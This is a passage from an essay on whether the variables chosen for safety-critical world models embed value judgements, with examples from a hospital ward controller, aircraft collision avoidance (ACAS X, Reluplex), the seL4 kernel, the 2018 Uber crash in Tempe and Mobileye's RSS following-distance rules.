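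That is good enough for a controller that always takes the best action. But a gatekeeper has to judge whether actions are bad, and how bad. In the smaller grid world, it could not distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. Any team that reuses a controller's model for safety checks should therefore find out which of these rules the model's builders applied.

Dropping pain from the ward model fails the three-question test if the reward came only from the builders. The models with and without pain make the same survival predictions. But people who accept the same medical facts disagree about how much extra risk of death, if any, is worth taking to relieve severe pain, so leaving pain out can change a contested verdict. No specification written only in the smaller model's variables can bring pain back in.

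### Leaving the reward out

An engineer might try to remove the value judgement by merging only states that behave alike whatever the reward. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define a condition for this that doesn't use the reward. They call a grouping of states homogeneous if, for each action, all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group.

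By itself, this condition is too easy to satisfy. If a modeller puts every state of the ward into one group, there are no other groups to move to, so the grouping is homogeneous, but the resulting model has only one state and represents no change. Requiring merged states to earn equal rewards under every reward function that anyone might propose would be too strict, because for any two different states somebody could propose one that favours one state over the other, and no merger would be allowed.

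Dean and Givan's algorithm avoids both extremes by starting with a grouping that the user supplies and finding the coarsest homogeneous grouping that keeps its distinctions. For a single patient on the ward, if the user first separates the living from the dead, the algorithm has to split stable from unstable patients, because their chances of dying differ. It stops with three groups (stable, unstable and dead), which don't distinguish patients by pain. If the user instead first separates patients in pain from everyone else, the algorithm ends with all five detailed states. Death ends pain, so the chance of being in pain at the end of a shift depends on the chance of surviving it. Both results are homogeneous and both calculations are correct, but the user's first distinction determines whether the model includes pain.

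This is still an improvement on using the reward, because including pain in the starting groups requires deciding only that it matters, not how much. A doctor who would accept no extra risk of death to relieve pain and one who would accept considerable extra risk can agree on the groups and argue about the specification later. However, including pain gives the ten-patient model 1,024 times as many states, and each further yes-or-no variable per patient would multiply the number by 1,024 again.

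Modellers can also save space by recording only how many patients are of each kind, provided that patients in the same condition have the same prospects and the controller's orders refer to a kind of patient rather than a bed. Ten living patients can divide among the four kinds in only 286 ways, so this model is smaller than the one that drops pain, and it still includes pain. However, it doesn't track individual patients, so it cannot express a rule that nobody should be left in pain for two shifts running. Both ways of saving space are compatible with accuracy. A palliative-care nurse would probably choose the counts, but a lawyer acting for one neglected patient would not.

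### What a sound abstraction guarantees

Exact mergers are rare in practice. Suppose that pain does slightly affect survival, so that without a nurse 30 per cent of unstable patients die if comfortable and 34 per cent if in pain. The merger then does not satisfy the equations above. It can still be a *sound abstraction*, the standard that Dalrymple and colleagues set for their Level 4 world models, as long as the simple model covers everything that the detailed model can do. This means that any result of taking a step in the detailed model and then simplifying must also be reachable by simplifying first and then taking a step in the simple model.

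On the ward, a sound model that omits pain would put an unstable patient's risk of dying without a nurse between 30 and 34 per cent. A verifier has to allow for the whole range. If the specification sets a limit of 35 per cent, the proof succeeds and holds for every patient. If the limit is 32 per cent, the proof fails even for comfortable patients, whose real risk is 30 per cent. The simplification causes false alarms but never a false pass. This is the right way for a safety check to err, and a serious advantage over a model that uses the average.

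Soundness doesn't determine which simple model to build. A model with one state, in which anything from no deaths to ten may follow any action, is sound but can be used to prove almost nothing. The model without pain is sound, and so is one that records pain and ignores stability, provided its ranges are wide enough. A modeller chooses between them according to what somebody wants to prove. Because the model without pain is guaranteed to miss no behaviour, any limit proved with it on the risk of death applies to a patient in pain. The guarantee doesn't protect her against the pain itself, because none of the model's states record it.

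Grounding the model in physics would not change this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone and that have to come from data. Somebody also has to choose which measured changes in the cells count as poisoning.

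### Causal variables at different levels

Accuracy rules out some choices of variables, such as total cholesterol. Doctors once thought it an important factor in heart disease, but when researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it, some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attribute the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on the heart unless we specify how it is raised, since two diets can raise it equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects.

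Rubenstein and colleagues state a general condition for a simple causal model to be consistent with a detailed one. In symbols,

P^i_{τ(X)} = P_Y^{do(ω(i))} for every intervention i that the detailed model allows.

The function τ summarises the detailed variables X as the simple variables Y, and ω translates each intervention on X into one on Y. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. If one intervention can build on another in the detailed model, its translation must also be able to build on the other's translation in the simple model. Total cholesterol fails the first condition because two interventions with the same translation have different results.

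That verdict doesn't depend on anyone's values. A cardiologist and a hospital accountant who disagree about almost everything should both give up total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, because its rival fits the evidence better. Here the answer to the first question of the three-question test is no, and the engineering view is right.

The same paper contains a theorem that counts against the engineering view. If a variable affects nothing else in the model, modellers can delete it, and the smaller model is exactly consistent with the larger. Pain on the ward affects only later pain, so the modellers can treat the whole series as one variable and delete it. Things that people value for their own sake often come at the end of a causal chain. A patient may want comfort even if it has no further effect on anything the hospital measures. In a model of a single shift, deaths at the end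 of the shift have no effects either, so by the same theorem the modellers could delete death and keep pain. They keep death because they care about it, though consistency doesn't require it.

Averages behave similarly. For a simple class of linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model of averages is exactly consistent with the detailed one if each cause has the same total effect, summed over everything it influences. Suppose the ward has two wings, and an hour of nursing improves total health by the same amount in either wing. A model that tracks only average nursing hours and average health then correctly predicts the effect of every staffing plan on average health. But it doesn't distinguish between splitting eight hours equally between the wings and giving them all to one. A power grid model that adds up the unserved energy of two districts likewise omits how the shortfall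 is divided between them.

The condition also depends on which interventions the detailed model allows. The paper warns that its examples would not be exact if that model allowed more, so a simplification can stop being consistent when someone gains a new way to act. The paper also leaves counterfactual reasoning for later work. This matters for the harm formula because two models can predict the same effects for every intervention but give different answers about who would have fared better without the AI.

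Rubenstein and colleagues say they provide no criterion for choosing among the exact simplifications of a model. They write that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model". The choice must depend on what people want the model for, unless the world has natural categories that any good modeller would find, as some researchers suppose.

### States that depend on goals

Some cognitive scientists go further and argue that a goal produces the states. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) observes that hungry people sort objects by whether they can eat them, and cold people sort the same objects by whether they give heat. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) builds a theory on this idea. It criticises the usual division of a world model into a state representation, which describes, and a reward function, which evaluates, for assuming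 that the description comes first and is independent of the evaluation.

Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that rank equally belong to the same state, which they call *telic*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. In their example, a walker can take any of six routes to the park. If she only wants to get there, all six routes form a single state. If she also wants coffee, and only some of the routes pass her favourite café, that state splits in two, even though the streets haven't changed.

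Real agents cannot detect tiny differences, so the theory treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of the desired result differ by no more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a 10 per cent chance matches 14, and 14 matches 18, but 10 does not match 18, so someone still has to decide where one state ends and the next begins. Any hospital that merges patients with "similar" risks has to make the same decision.

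How much this supports the opponents of neutrality is debatable. The theory concerns people and animals, and Amir and colleagues describe its predictions about the brain as speculative. They present the theory as an extension of standard reinforcement learning and allow that assuming a true underlying set of states may be useful for designing artificial systems with well-defined tasks. A ward controller is arguably such a system. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2025) makes a related philosophical argument, also about humans and other animals, that an agent's values can lie in how it divides up the space of possibilities, as well as in the value of actions and the reward of outcomes. If that is right, an auditor who inspects only a system's reward has not seen all of its values.

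In the 2025 theory, goals also adapt to states. One simulated agent walks along a line and tries to end in a target region, with a limit on how far it can change its behaviour at each update. When the target's centre moves from 2 to 2.5, the agent can't reach it within that limit. The algorithm adds an intermediate state and revises the goal to rank that state between the agent's starting point and the target. This is sensible for a creature with limited powers, but it would be alarming in a safety specification, because the specification would change to suit what the system could manage. A hospital does much the same if it finds pain too expensive to model and settles for a specification about survival.

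### Refinement on demand

The engineer's most practical reply is to start with a coarse model and refine it whenever a specification needs a new distinction. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, among ways of learning models from data, methods that start with a coarse three-dimensional model and refine it step by step.

Much of the mathematics for this already exists. If a patients' group asks for a rule about pain, the modellers can add pain to the starting groups and run Dean and Givan's algorithm again. Any limit already proved on the risk of death still holds if the coarse model was a sound abstraction of the finer one. The controller would need to change, however, because a controller that never receives information about pain cannot reliably follow a rule about it.

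But the algorithm can only divide groups of states that someone has already described in detail. If the ward has never recorded pain, the algorithm can't separate states that differ only in pain, and the hospital faces the same delay as a grid operator without district meters. The hospital can guard against this by recording more than its present model uses, though this takes some staff time and reduces patients' privacy.

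Refinement on demand also assumes that the people who need a distinction can ask for it. In the example of the walk to the park, the woman who wants coffee sorts the routes herself, so her new wish changes her representation at once. A patient in pain on the ward relies on a model that someone else controls. She may be too ill to complain, or may not know that software decides when a nurse comes. Even a relative who complains will probably ask for more nurses rather than another state variable.

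Walsh and colleagues offer a way to anticipate requests. Their algorithm takes a sample of tasks, works out which features each one needs, and keeps every feature that at least one task needs. A hospital could do the same with specifications from patients, nurses and relatives, and build a model that includes every feature those specifications need. Walsh and colleagues warn that the selected features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the eventual task is rare. If one specification in 20 mentions pain, a random sample of ten will miss pain about 60 per cent of the time, and the hospital would need a sample of about 60 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Those figures assume that the sample includes patients. If the hospital collects specifications only from its managers, even a large sample may never include one that mentions pain.

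## Aircraft collision avoidance and verified software

Defenders of the engineering view need a real system whose variables left the moral questions open, and the best candidate is the software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Engineers designed the ACAS X family of systems to succeed it, including ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for large drones.

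### From rules to a table of costs

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over several decades. Together, those rules set the balance between safety and needless alarms. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) complain of "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". They propose that engineers instead model how aircraft, sensors and pilots behave, mostly from recorded data, and let a computer find the best advice according to "agreed-upon performance metrics".

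Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, lists five state variables for the airliner version: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the current advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. If the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, the model records a near mid-air collision and adds a large penalty. Each advisory adds a small penalty. A reversal, such as telling a pilot to climb five seconds after telling them to descend, adds an especially heavy one.

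A program then works out the lowest expected cost from every situation s with k steps to go:

J_k(s) = min_a [ C(s, a) + Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) · J_{k−1}(s′) ]

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advisory a in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that situation s′ follows. The program starts from the moment of possible collision, works backwards and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates its situation every second and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

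Predictions about aircraft and pilots go into T, and judgements about how bad things are go into C, so two people can agree on every state variable and probability but disagree about C. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advisory would cut the chance of a near collision from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If later steps are ignored, it would prevent one near collision for about every 1,100 times it was given. Someone who would accept 10,000 needless alerts to prevent one near collision would want the advisory, and someone who would accept only 500 would not.

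### Changing only the costs

This disagreement exists in aviation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision. A system that alerts too often disturbs pilots and controllers, and pilots may stop trusting it.

Lepird's master's thesis at MIT shows how people can adjust the balance between near collisions and alerts without changing the variables. In a small test, Lepird varied two of the system's parameters and scored each design by how close it came to a target rate of near collisions and a target rate of alerts. The near-collision target initially had 99 per cent of the weight. An expert then compared pairs of designs, and an algorithm inferred from the answers that the weights should be about 51 per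 cent for near collisions and 49 per cent for alerts. These weights apply to reaching the two targets, so they do not imply that the expert considered an alert nearly as bad as a collision. The search then produced designs that suited the expert better.

The full exercise tuned eight penalties and measured twelve aspects of performance. Lepird's team showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research project SESAR, possible manufacturers and pilots' associations. These groups said the designs did better than necessary on two metrics and should improve on three others. For two of those three, they would accept worse results on the first pair if necessary. After their comparisons, the weight on one neglected metric rose from 5 to 23 per cent, and the next round of designs improved on all three. Lepird warns that some of the gain may have come from searching for longer.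 None of these requests required adding a state variable.

A better model can also make the moral disagreement matter less. In simulations that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, TCAS cut the risk of a near collision to 9.0 per cent of the risk with no system, and ACAS X cut it to 4.8 per cent. ACAS X also gave 40 per cent fewer alerts overall, so someone who cares only about preventing collisions and someone who cares only about limiting alerts should both prefer it.

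The cost table contains some factual assumptions as well as values. Lepird says reversals carry a heavy penalty because contradictory advice can undermine pilots' faith in the system. That is a prediction about pilots, but the five variables don't include this faith, so the designers represent the effect as a cost. Anyone who wants to lower the penalty may be disputing the psychology rather than the ethics, but they can lower it for either reason.

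### The drone version and its neural networks

ACAS Xu can tell a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table for turns, which uses seven variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the drone's heading
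- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.

The first version of the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by deleting states in regions where the scores change smoothly, which left 120 million states and a file of more than two gigabytes. Because the scores depend on the costs, the costs also affect which states can be deleted, much as the reward determined which patients a ward model could merge. But the engineers delete states only after the main calculation, so if the costs change, they have to rerun the program but not redesign the model.

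The two-gigabyte table was still too large for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to approximate it. A later design used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. An engineer can inspect a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for situations between the entries, and some of those could be wrong.

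Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a program that searches for inputs that make a network break a stated rule, and can prove that there are none. They checked ten rules on various subsets of the 45 networks. Six held on every network tested, including two that require a network never to report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead. A seventh held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on an eighth, which concerned only one network, and found inputs that broke the other two.

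One of these failures was a fault in a network. With plenty of vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network could give an answer that was inconsistent with the table, and its developers planned to retrain it. The other failure involved a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the check finished, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The experts decided that this behaviour was acceptable and dropped the rule. They could recognise the reason for the failure because the previous advisory was already one of the model's variables, and dropping the rule required no change to the model.

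These proofs relate the networks' inputs to their outputs but don't model how aircraft move, so they don't show that a drone following the networks' advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with work that models the motion. They used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, with checks on the error, and acknowledge that this does not give a fully sound proof.

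Later research has aimed at guarantees closer to the outcome that matters. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies its method to networks with five state variables, based on the open-source project VerticalCAS. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the open-source networks for vertical and horizontal avoidance as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X, so a guarantee for one of them doesn't automatically apply to a system in service. The variables and advisories have changed much less than the methods. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table in yet another way but lists the same seven variables and five advisories as Julian and colleagues.

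### What the variables leave out

Some omissions showed up in the data. Aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways fly near each other on purpose, and in simulations of these landings the 2012 version of ACAS X gave 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the extra advisories to the model, which did not explicitly represent parallel approaches, and say that fixing the problem may require more information from the neighbouring aircraft. The missing distinction produced needless alerts, and ordinary testing found it, as the engineering view expects.

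Differences between aircraft are partly a matter of fact as well. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an overview from a computing centre, explains that engineers have made separate versions of the system for airliners, large drones, small drones and helicopters. But a system has to detect an aircraft before any of the variables can describe it. Burgess, Altman and Wood (1994), in *TCAS*, point out that TCAS detects only aircraft that carry a radar transponder. TCAS will not warn of a light aircraft without one, however heavily the designers penalise collisions. ACAS X can accept data from other sensors, such as radar and cameras, which should reduce this gap.

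Neither list of variables includes the number of people on board or what is on the ground below. Usually this makes no difference, because avoiding the collision protects everyone, including people on the ground. It could matter if a drone had time to avoid only one of two intruders, a two-seat aeroplane and another drone. Julian and colleagues say the system can handle several intruders either by considering only the worst case or by adding up the scores for each. Neither method gives the aeroplane extra weight for carrying people. Most people would probably want it to get some extra weight, though they might disagree about how much if the second drone were likely to fall on a crowd.

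The seven variables fail the three-question test for this dilemma. Adding a variable for whether the intruder has people on board would hardly change the forecasts of where it will fly, so the evidence fits both sets of variables. The addition could change a contested verdict, and no choice of costs over the existing variables can replace it. Engineers could prepare one table for crewed intruders and another for drones and switch between them, but that amounts to adding the variable, and only they can do it. How much the failure matters depends on how often such encounters happen. They are presumably very rare in open airspace and less rare over a city full of delivery drones.

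The disagreements that Lepird records are all about how to balance the metrics, which is good evidence that insiders with different interests could share the vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the list of groups consulted includes no passengers and nobody who lives under a flight path. The pairwise comparisons could also adjust only the weights of the twelve metrics, and none of those weights would have let a resident express a preference for fewer collisions over towns, even if that meant more over the sea.

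Lepird prints the weights and values of those twelve metrics but withholds their names, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Readers can see that somebody gave 23 per cent of the weight to metric 12, but not what that metric is. Confining values to a cost table lets outsiders argue about them only if somebody publishes the full table.

### A kernel and a clock

Verified software, the first area the Safeguarded AI programme has now turned to, is a second case that favours the engineers. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its developers proved that the code meets a formal specification, given a model of the machine it runs on. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles. Ammann reports that they held up under sustained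 attack by teams of testers, even on a manned helicopter.

The rule that one program must not overwrite another's memory seems to raise no moral dispute. A pacifist may object to what people use the helicopter for, but adding variables to the kernel's model would not answer that objection.

The early models left out an important variable, time. A program can reveal a secret by how long it takes to respond. Imagine a password of eight lower-case letters and a program that checks them one by one, stopping at the first mistake. An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" may need up to 26⁸ guesses, or about 209 billion. An attacker who can also measure the delay can tell when the first letter is correct, because the program takes slightly longer to reject the guess. The attacker can then find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. A model that includes the program's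 answers but not its delays cannot represent this attack.

Whether omitting the clock is a mistake depends on what the proof is meant to show. If it is meant to show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, the conclusion is false in the real world, and a model with a clock predicts better. Anyone who wants secrecy should accept that correction, whatever their politics. The error resembles the missing arrow from power cuts to hospital admissions, where a certificate was valid in the model but wrong about the city. If the proof is meant to show only that one program cannot read another's memory, timing attacks don't refute it, and the model is incomplete for some purposes but not wrong.

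Values play some role in deciding which gap to close first. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size, so a team can't cover every kind of attack at once. A helicopter crew will mostly care that nobody takes over the controls, whereas a patient whose medical records share a computer with strangers' programs will care more about leaks. Closing the leak may also slow the system, for example if every password check has to take as long as the slowest one. A model with a clock lets people put that trade-off into the specification without making the helicopter crew worse off. So the omission of timing is better understood as a technical gap with unequal effects than as a moral position built into the model.

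### Why the engineers do well here

An outsider can read a list of only five or seven variables in a minute and ask what is missing. The people affected also largely agree on what counts as a disaster. Nobody in either aircraft gains from a collision, and the airline passengers who put up with an unnecessary climb are among the people a necessary climb would save. In the power grid example, by contrast, South gained at North's expense, so how the model divided the city mattered to both.

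ACAS X also deals only with the short time before a possible collision, after other people have decided where aircraft may fly, how much noise is tolerable and who must carry which equipment. Burgess and colleagues describe a rule that required TCAS II in American aircraft with more than thirty seats. The designers of the collision logic could leave Congress and the regulator to decide whether passengers in a twenty-seat aircraft deserved the same protection. Part of the model's neutrality therefore comes from decisions that others had already made.

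Drones make some of these conditions harder to meet. A needless turn burdens the drone's operator, while most of the danger falls on people in other aircraft or on the ground. The operator and the people in danger may still agree on the seven variables, but they have less reason to agree on how to weigh needless turns against that danger, and people on the ground have more reason to ask for an eighth variable.

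## Automated driving: which road users are modelled and what is assumed of them

Collision avoidance software for airliners deals mostly with trained pilots who follow the same procedures. A self-driving car encounters children, cyclists and jaywalkers, so its designers must decide which kinds of road user to model and what behaviour to expect from each. In 2018, a self-driving car whose designers had made no allowance for jaywalkers killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

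### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 44 miles an hour when it hit Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. She died at the scene. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone.

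In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
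| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
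| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's label kept changing, so for more than four seconds the software did not predict that she would walk across the road, although the sensors tracked her throughout.

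Labelling Herzberg correctly might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never gave Herzberg that label because, according to NTSB, she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

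The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if its maximum permitted braking, 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), could prevent the collision altogether. By then, braking at that rate could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

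The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The remark about jaywalkers comes from the factual part of the report. In its formal findings, the NTSB made the broader point that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify a person crossing between junctions and predict her path.

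### An engineering error or unequal protection?

There is strong evidence that this was an ordinary engineering error. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and the company's training course taught them to watch for jaywalkers. Uber therefore had the information to know that a model in which pedestrians cross only at crosswalks made worse predictions than one in which they may cross anywhere.

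After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and so that crossing was a possible goal for any pedestrian. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, braked soon afterwards and did not hit her. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The exact figures deserve some caution because both companies were testing their own products and Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

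The three-question test supports the engineers' reading at the first question, because the rival vocabularies did not fit the evidence equally well. The loss of tracking history also had nothing to do with the law, since a cyclist riding legally would have lost hers too if her label had kept switching between "bicycle" and "other".

The case for the other reading starts with the pedestrians the software left out. Arizona law requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to all vehicles, and bans crossing between adjacent junctions with traffic signals except at a marked crosswalk. Uber's software could assign the goal of crossing to roughly those pedestrians the law allowed to cross. But the same law requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". The software's list of goals reflected the pedestrian's duty but not the driver's.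 A designer could produce this pattern by using the rules of the road as a guide to what people do, without any opinion about what jaywalkers deserve.

A team's measure of accuracy can hide such a gap. The city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the site in 24 hours, compared with an average of 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. Pedestrians and cyclists were about one in 200 of the road users there. If the software misread every one of them, a score averaged over all road users would barely fall, but a score weighted by how badly each mistake could injure someone would fall a lot. Choosing between these scores involves a value judgement, although people are unlikely to dispute it when the mistake can kill.

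The decision to delay and limit braking was more clearly a trade-off between people. Sudden braking endangers the car's occupants and people in vehicles behind, while failing to brake endangers pedestrians. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Uber could change the length of the delay and the braking limits without adding a variable to the model. It later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast, while reducing its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. People who knew about these settings could argue about them, as they could about the values that aircraft engineers confine to a cost table.

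The software's treatment of jaywalkers was a mistake, and it most endangered people who were not following the rules. Correcting such a mistake does not guarantee equal protection, because designers might build software that predicts jaywalkers perfectly and still decide that the car is not responsible for avoiding them.

### A formula for the safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a formal model of who must do what on the road. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others cannot avoid one that swerves into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident.

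They also reject test driving as a way of proving safety. To show that a system kills no more than one person per billion hours, a company would need to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software. RSS offers a proof instead. It turns the "duty of care", the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, into five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
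2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when someone else fails to yield.
4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

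or zero if this comes out negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the braking that the rear car is then sure to achieve
- B, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

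Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about the speed of the car in Tempe. The response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21.5 metres during its response time and reaches 23 metres per second. If its assured braking b is 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres. If b is 6 m/s² instead, the rear car needs 44.1 metres to stop after its response time, and the safe gap is 40.6 metres.

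The proof works by induction. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of d, it cannot hit the front car during this time as long as the front car brakes no harder than B. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

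### How the assumptions divide risk, delay and blame

The proof works with many values of b and B, but the designers' choice of values affects people on the road. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane at 20 metres per second carries about 1,060 cars an hour with b at 4 m/s² and about 1,580 with b at 6 m/s². The higher flow saves time for everyone in the queue. But if a car's designers promise braking of 6 m/s² and it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it can hit a stationary car in front at about 13 metres per second, or 30 miles an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, which would reduce this risk.

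B is an assumption about someone else's behaviour, namely how hard the car in front will brake. Many cars can brake harder than 8 m/s² on a dry road, and if one does, the proof no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider removing the limit, which means treating every car in front as if it were stationary. In the example, this would increase the safe gap from 62.6 to 87.6 metres and cut the lane's capacity to about 780 cars an hour. They reject this option as too defensive for normal traffic.

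The same number, which looks like a fact about brakes, also imposes a duty on the driver in front and determines blame. In RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if they failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation, and a proper response by the front car includes braking no harder than B. A driver who brakes at 9 m/s² with another car too close behind therefore shares responsibility for the collision, or bears all of it if the rear car did everything required.

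The same rules apply to pedestrians, with different parameters and an added rule about who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority. If a pedestrian standing in the road takes half a second to respond, and accelerates and brakes at up to 2 m/s², she could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so cars must be able to stop outside that distance. On some roads with pavements, cars have priority and may travel at normal speed without allowing for someone running out. But if a pedestrian steps into the road while a car still has room to stop, the car must brake for her.

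Under these rules, a car with the parameters above would have had to stop for Herzberg. She was already in the road 5.6 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was 350 feet (107 metres) away. At the Volvo's speed, a car with assured braking of 4 m/s² needs about 86 metres to stop, including response time. RSS therefore protects people who break traffic laws if they do so far enough ahead of the car.

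If she had stepped out 75 metres ahead, responsibility could have depended on the value of b. With assured braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 65 metres to stop, so it would have had to stop. With assured braking of 4 m/s², the car would not have been at a safe distance when she entered the road, and under the rule for pedestrians it would not be responsible for hitting her. A lower value of b gives the car in front a longer gap but reduces the cases in which the car is responsible for hitting a pedestrian. The fifth rule partly offsets this, because the car must still avoid her if it can do so without causing another accident.

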